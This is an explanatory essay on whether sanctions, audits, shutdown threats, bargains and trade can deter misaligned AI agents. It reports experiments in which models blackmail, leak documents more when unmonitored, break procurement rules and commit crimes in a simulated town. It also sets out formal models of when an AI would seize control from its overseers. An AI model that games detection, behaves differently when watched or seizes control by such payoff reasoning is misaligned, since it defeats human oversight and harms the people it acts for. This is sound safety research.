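Developers could avoid some of this guesswork by building a penalty into the agent. In *'Hard AI Crime'*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) imagine a trading agent that maximises a utility function based only on its user's interests. Manipulating the market is worth 10 if undetected and 8 if detected, because detection harms the user's reputation. Honest trading is worth 2. With a 20% chance of detection, manipulation is worth 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6, so the agent manipulates. A penalty of 100 for detected manipulation lowers this to 0.2 × (−92) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4, so the agent trades honestly.

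Any sanction above 38 would deter manipulation in this example. But if the agent found a way to cut the chance of detection to 5%, manipulation would be worth 4.9 even with a sanction of 100. An agent that cares about the law only because of its sanctions therefore has a reason to avoid detection as well as a reason to obey.

Nerantzi and Sartor argue that the economic theory of crime suits a machine with an explicit utility function better than it suits people. People often miscalculate, and their moral rights limit how far a state can punish them just to deter others. The two authors acknowledge that such machines are still rare. A language model has no explicit utility function to which a developer could add a sanction, so researchers have to test whether threats change its behaviour.

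### Telling agents about audits

*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, reports a test of deterrence on Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers used the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, whose designers deliberately left models no other way to achieve their goals. The prompt gave the probability of an audit as 0, 5%, 10%, 50% or 95%. As this probability rose, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, and the models mentioned the probability more often in their reasoning.

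Telling the models who would suffer had no consistent effect. In one version engineers would lose their jobs, and in another the company would deactivate other copies of the agent. The models generally acknowledged these consequences and carried on. The second version is slight evidence against the idea that an agent would behave well to protect its copies.

The effect of the stated audit probability fits the payoff formula, but mentioning an audit also hints at what the developer wants. When the researchers told the models that the scenario was an evaluation, Opus 4 hardly changed and R1 misbehaved somewhat less. Sonnet 4's misbehavior rate fell to about where it was when an audit was very likely. Sonnet 4 may have been responding to the idea of being watched rather than to the odds of a penalty.

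*From 8B to Frontier*, a LessWrong post about 22 models, has the same ambiguity. The researchers told models either that a compliance team would review their actions or that no human would. GPT-4.1 blackmailed someone in 71% of monitored runs and 95% of unmonitored ones. A direct instruction not to jeopardise human safety cut the rate much more, to 9%. DeepSeek V3.2's rate barely changed with monitoring (94% and 98%). The newest Claude and GPT models had rates of 0% or 1% whatever the prompt said about monitoring.

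If a model calculates its chance of getting caught, monitoring should matter most for acts that it would otherwise commit and could hide. DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked documents in 65% of monitored runs and 87% of unmonitored ones, but monitoring made almost no difference to how often it blackmailed someone. The paper reporting these results suggests that the model was hiding leaks strategically, but acknowledges that a model might read the mention of a compliance team as an instruction to behave safely. Announcing an audit that couldn't detect the misconduct, such as a check of the agent's spelling, could separate these explanations, because a calculating agent should ignore it.

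The newest models' low rates are also hard to interpret, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the scenario as a test. Penalising visible signs of misconduct can train a model to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it.

### When a small fine makes things worse

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested deterrence in a setting where the costs are easy to calculate. Twelve language models each played a company's purchasing agent choosing a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the rule cost the company an extra $2,400.

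An agent that cares only about the company's money should break the rule if the chance of an audit times the fine is less than 2,400. The agents saw the size of the fine but only a few words about the chance of an audit, with no number, so the last column uses probabilities that the researchers assumed for their analysis.

| Fine (dollars) | Stated chance of an audit | Chance at which obeying breaks even | Expected fine (dollars) |
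|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | "Unlikely but possible" | 1 | 480 |
| 4,800 | "Possible" | 1/2 | 2,400 |
| 7,200 | "Likely" | 1/3 | 5,760 |

The smallest fine is too low to deter a calculating agent unless an audit is certain. Still, a fine can't make breaking the rule more profitable than having no fine at all, so adding one shouldn't reduce compliance. For seven of the twelve models it did, and the other five continued to obey every time. This table shows how often some of the models chose a certified supplier:

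| Model | Rule is mandatory, no fine | Rule is mandatory, small fine | Rule is optional, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 71% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 18% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 27% |

Each figure comes from at most 25 runs, so a fall of a few points means little, but the falls for Gemini and Gemma are too large to dismiss.

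Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now felt they could pay to do so. The purchasing agents may likewise have started treating the fine as the price of breaking the rule.

A simpler explanation doesn't require any change in how the agent thinks about rules. An agent that reads only that the law requires certified suppliers has to guess the penalty. If it guesses a 30% chance of a $10,000 fine, it expects to lose $3,000 by disobeying, so it obeys. When it learns that the fine is only $2,400 and an audit is unlikely, it should switch to disobeying. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the prompt introduced a low fine and a low chance of an audit together. Researchers could separate them by telling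 the agent that audits are rare without mentioning any fine.

Neither explanation covers everything Gemini did, since the wording of the rule influenced it more than the money did. With the large fine, Gemini obeyed every time when the rule was mandatory, but only 18% of the time when the prompt called the rule optional and warned that uncertified suppliers might cost extra. In both cases, the expected fine was the same and well above the $2,400 saving, and uncertified suppliers delivered faster.

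Other parts of the prompt also affected compliance more than the fine did. When the prompt stated the rule neutrally and mentioned the small fine, Grok complied in 8% of runs. Adding that a similar company had been fined raised this to 92%, perhaps because it made an audit seem more likely. In the same setting, a user's claim to face an urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less.

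The company, not the agent, would have paid these fines. The experiment therefore shows that some agents weigh costs on their user's behalf, as Nerantzi and Sartor's trading agent does, but not that any of them has something of its own to lose.

### Punishment in a simulated town

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town in which AI agents talk, work and vote, but can also punch or intimidate each other, steal, and burn down buildings. All ten agents ran on the same Grok model. Each agent earned Influence, a score that determined its pay, and lost some of it when somebody proved that it had committed a crime.

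In the most informative of the four studies, victims and witnesses could report crimes from anywhere in the town. Proof depended on witnesses and often failed under one system, while under the other a signed record of every action proved any report of a real crime. The researchers ran each system five times, for two simulated days.

| | Witnesses | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Reports proved | 21 of 50 | 36 of 39 |
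| All crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Crimes by the main offender | 126 | 107 |
| Crimes by the other nine agents | 28 | 11 |

The main offender, an agent called Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Punished agents typically committed another crime within an hour of simulated time. Anchor's instructions told it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as something to avoid. Punishing Anchor was therefore a little like retaliating against a group that attacks to provoke retaliation.

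A calculating agent with ordinary goals might also have kept intimidating others. Each act of intimidation earned 80 Influence, and a proven report took away 210. The agents reported about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was about 69 with the signed record and 34 with witnesses. To make intimidation unprofitable, they would have had to report more than 38% of crimes with the signed record, or 78% with witnesses.

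The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when proof was certain, although crime was still worthwhile by this calculation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that the prompts also differed: agents read in one that a reported crime was always proven, and in the other only that it might be. The agents may have responded to the statement rather than the penalties. In an earlier study in the same town, removing the effects of Influence didn't clearly reduce crime, which also suggests that the agents weren't calculating closely.

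This is weak evidence about AI agents in general. The researchers used a single model, which they chose because the original Grok town had been especially violent, and one agent with hostile instructions committed most of the crimes. They also had an interest in the result because they had helped design the record-keeping system they were testing. To limit bias, they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

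Blocking crimes worked much better than punishing them. When the software blocked every attempt, there were no crimes, as the design guaranteed. In one run the software allowed a limited number of each type of crime, and agents that reached the limit for intimidation started punching instead, another case of substitution.

### When a threat of shutdown backfires

The threat of shutdown deters an AI agent only if good behaviour makes shutdown less likely. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a misaligned AI would expect people to switch it off even if it harmed no one, because it uses resources and produces nothing they want. Threatening to switch it off for harming someone would then not deter it.

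Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an agent that can either cooperate or seize control from its human overseers. Suppose it earns 1 unit of reward in each period that it runs, and values each period's reward at 99% of the previous one's. If it cooperates, there is a chance $p$ in each period that people will shut it down permanently. Seizing control removes that risk but has a one-time cost $C$. The two options are worth

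$$\text{cooperate} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99(1-p)}, \qquad \text{seize control} = \frac{0.99}{1 - 0.99} - C = 99 - C$$

With a 1% chance of shutdown in each period, cooperating is worth about 50, so the agent seizes control if the losses from doing so are less than about 49. If the chance is 0.1%, cooperating is worth about 91, and the agent seizes control only if the losses are less than 8. If there is no chance of shutdown, cooperating is worth 100 and the agent never seizes control.

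An AI agent that risks being shut down however it behaves has a reason to rebel, much as people can under indiscriminate repression.

Saklakov assumes that rebellion always succeeds, which makes it look more attractive than it would usually be. If a failed attempt left the agent with nothing, the agent would need at least a 51% chance of success for rebellion to be worthwhile, even if the attempt itself involved no losses. The result also depends on the agent's patience. An agent that valued each period's reward half as much as the previous period's would never seize control in this model.

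Sanctions can sometimes work without deterring anyone, as when arresting a militant prevents an attack. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a population of AI systems that developers copy, modify and retire. Aligned systems give some of their resources to people, while misaligned ones keep everything, so misaligned systems spread unless monitors catch them and take away enough of their resources.

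Suppose aligned systems give away 20% of their resources, and monitors catch half of the misaligned systems. The monitors then have to take at least 40% of the resources of each one they catch for misaligned systems to lose as much on average as aligned ones give away. If they take 60%, the average misaligned system loses 30% and misaligned systems die out. But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, some of them will be misaligned too and won't do their job. Once more than a third of the population is misaligned, the average loss falls below 20% and misaligned systems take over.

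### Why a bargain might fail

Concessions have sometimes worked on human militants when punishment did not, so some researchers have asked whether people could bargain with a misaligned AI. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model of war to this question. In the model, deals fail because the two sides disagree about who would win, as can happen when rebels are overconfident, or because they can't trust each other to keep a deal.

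Goldstein expects both problems to be worse between people and AI. People find it hard to measure what an AI system can do or to understand how it works, and it may interpret the same evidence differently. A system may also have a reason to hide its abilities. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* notes that researchers can already make language models deliberately underperform on tests.

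Trust is difficult because AI systems may quickly become more powerful. Suppose people and an AI are dividing resources worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting a war. The AI has a 20% chance of winning now, but this will soon rise to 60%. Fighting now is worth 80 − 10 = 70 to people. If they wait, the AI will expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, so it won't accept less, and people will get at most 50. They therefore do better by attacking immediately.

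Both sides would prefer a deal in which the AI took only 20, even after it became stronger. People would get 80 instead of 70, and the AI would get 20 instead of the 10 it could expect from fighting now. But once the AI could get 50, it would have a reason to break its promise, and people can foresee this. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, which would make such promises easier to believe.

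People and AI systems may also struggle to agree on limits to a war. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's civilians and cities, but an AI may have neither, in which case the two sides couldn't make that trade. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems territory or a role in democratic institutions, partly to create interests that each side would expect the other to respect.

### Trade as a reason for peace

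Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Corporations already have these rights, although they aren't conscious and their goals may conflict with the public's.

Their argument begins with a prisoner's dilemma. For illustration, suppose people and an AI each get 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1, although both could have had 3.

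Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI systems a right not to be switched off wouldn't solve this, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it, especially as the systems became more capable. The right would also benefit the AI only at people's expense. Contracts can benefit both sides. For example, people might provide computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease. A court could enforce many small contracts of this kind, but it couldn't enforce an agreement not to destroy each other, because the side that had been destroyed couldn't sue.

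If trade adds 5 to each side's payoff when neither attacks, peace is worth 8 to each. An AI that expects people to be peaceful then does better by being peaceful too, since attacking would give it only 4. But if it expects people to attack, it should still attack, because it would get 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. Trade can keep the peace between sides that already expect peace, but they still need some reason to trust each other at the start.

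The AI must also expect trade to continue. Suppose a successful attack is worth 10 to the AI and trade is worth 2 a year. Trade that lasts 20 years is worth 40, far more than the attack. If people have nothing useful to sell after three years, trade is worth only 6. Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain useful trading partners for longer than many others expect, partly because people may stay better than AI at some valuable activities. But property rights would let AI systems accumulate resources, which could make a later attack more likely to succeed.

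### Which offers would an agent accept?

Whether an offer is generous enough depends on the agent's goal as well as its chance of winning a fight. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of taking control of all the world's resources and will get nothing if it fails. People offer it a guaranteed 0.5% of those resources to cooperate.

Suppose an AI agent can accept an offer of a guaranteed 0.5% of all resources, or gamble on a 1% chance of getting everything and otherwise get nothing. An agent with linear utility values each additional unit of resources as much as the last, which is roughly true of an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. It values the offer at 0.005 and the gamble at 0.01, so it gambles. An agent whose utility is the square root of its share gains less from each additional unit. It values the offer at √0.005, or about 0.07, and the gamble at 0.01 × √1 = 0.01, so it accepts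 the offer.

The linear agent will reject anything below 1% of all resources, while the square-root agent will accept as little as 0.01%. The square-root agent should also accept the 0.5% offer if it thinks there is more than about a 14% chance that people will honor it, whereas the linear agent would have to put that chance above 50% to accept even a 2% offer.

Instrumental convergence may tell us that two agents both want resources, but that isn't enough to predict which of them would make a deal. Some goals might rule out bargaining altogether. If an agent treated its goal the way people treat a sacred value, a larger offer might not help and could even make it less cooperative, though nobody has shown that AI agents react this way.

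### Deals with today's models

Some researchers want to try much smaller deals before AI systems become powerful enough to win a fight. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, a developer might offer a misaligned model money or computing power to reveal its misalignment, report misconduct by other copies of itself or stop hiding its abilities. The model might accept if it were capable enough to attempt a takeover but not confident of succeeding.

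Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, gave Claude 3 Opus tasks it had reasons to object to, to see whether it would object openly instead of deceiving them. When they offered it a deal, which could include a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice, it accepted more than 75% of the time, and they paid. But offering money had no more effect than offering a chance to raise its objections with Fish. The model may have valued being heard more than the donation, or it may simply have followed an invitation to object.

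Transformer describes several obstacles to such deals:

- *Credibility.* Developers often deceive models in tests, so a model has good reason to suspect that an offer is another test. Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton propose that companies mark genuine offers with a label they never misuse, and compensate models they have deceived. A company that stopped deceiving models altogether would have to give up many of its safety tests.
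- *Verification.* A developer can check evidence that a model has tampered with a safety test. It can't check a promise never to attack people.
- *Unclear parties.* An agreement with one copy of a model may not bind the others.
- *Perverse incentives.* If a developer pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, a model could scheme, keep the evidence and sell it.
- *Unknown wants.* Nobody knows what would motivate a model, or whether it wants anything in a stable way.

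Even an honest deal may be bad for the model, because confessing gives its developer a reason to retrain it. A model trying to protect its goal would therefore need something in return that serves that goal after retraining. Peter Salib, who co-wrote *AI Rights for Human Safety*, points out that the model would also lose its chance to cooperate peacefully later.

The ethical questions depend partly on whether AI systems have interests. If they do, deceiving them may wrong them, and giving them some of what they want would be good in itself. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research argues that even if they don't, a developer could still use payments to change their behaviour. But people would then give up resources for no benefit if the change didn't last.

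### Deterring developers and operators instead

Governments that can't deter a committed attacker sometimes threaten the people who supply the attacker. The equivalent people for an AI agent are its developers and operators, who are easier to find. They have money and reputations to lose, and they can monitor the agent, retrain it or switch it off, so threatening them can work even if threats have no effect on the agent itself.

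Nerantzi and Sartor mainly propose deterring the machine, but their plan also places duties on people. Users might have to pay some penalties even if they had done nothing wrong. Companies that deploy an agent would have to make sure it either counts expected sanctions as costs or treats the law as a limit on what it may do. Nerantzi and Sartor leave open what criminal liability a company should face if it fails. Existing criminal law would still apply to people who intended the harm or should have foreseen it.

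For example, suppose careful monitoring costs a company $3 million and cuts the chance of a serious incident from 10% to 2%. If the penalty for an incident is $20 million, monitoring saves the company only $1.6 million on average, so it doesn't monitor. Monitoring becomes worthwhile when the penalty is above $37.5 million. A company with only $30 million in assets can't lose that much, so a larger penalty won't persuade it. A government could instead require the company to monitor its agents or buy insurance before it deploys them.

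Courts also need reliable evidence of what an agent did, and an operator may have a reason to falsify it. In another of their studies, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents in their town among three organisations and let one organisation run the whole system. When that organisation cheated, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them, and upheld all 55 of its accusations against innocent agents. When every organisation kept and checked its own copy of the record, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions.
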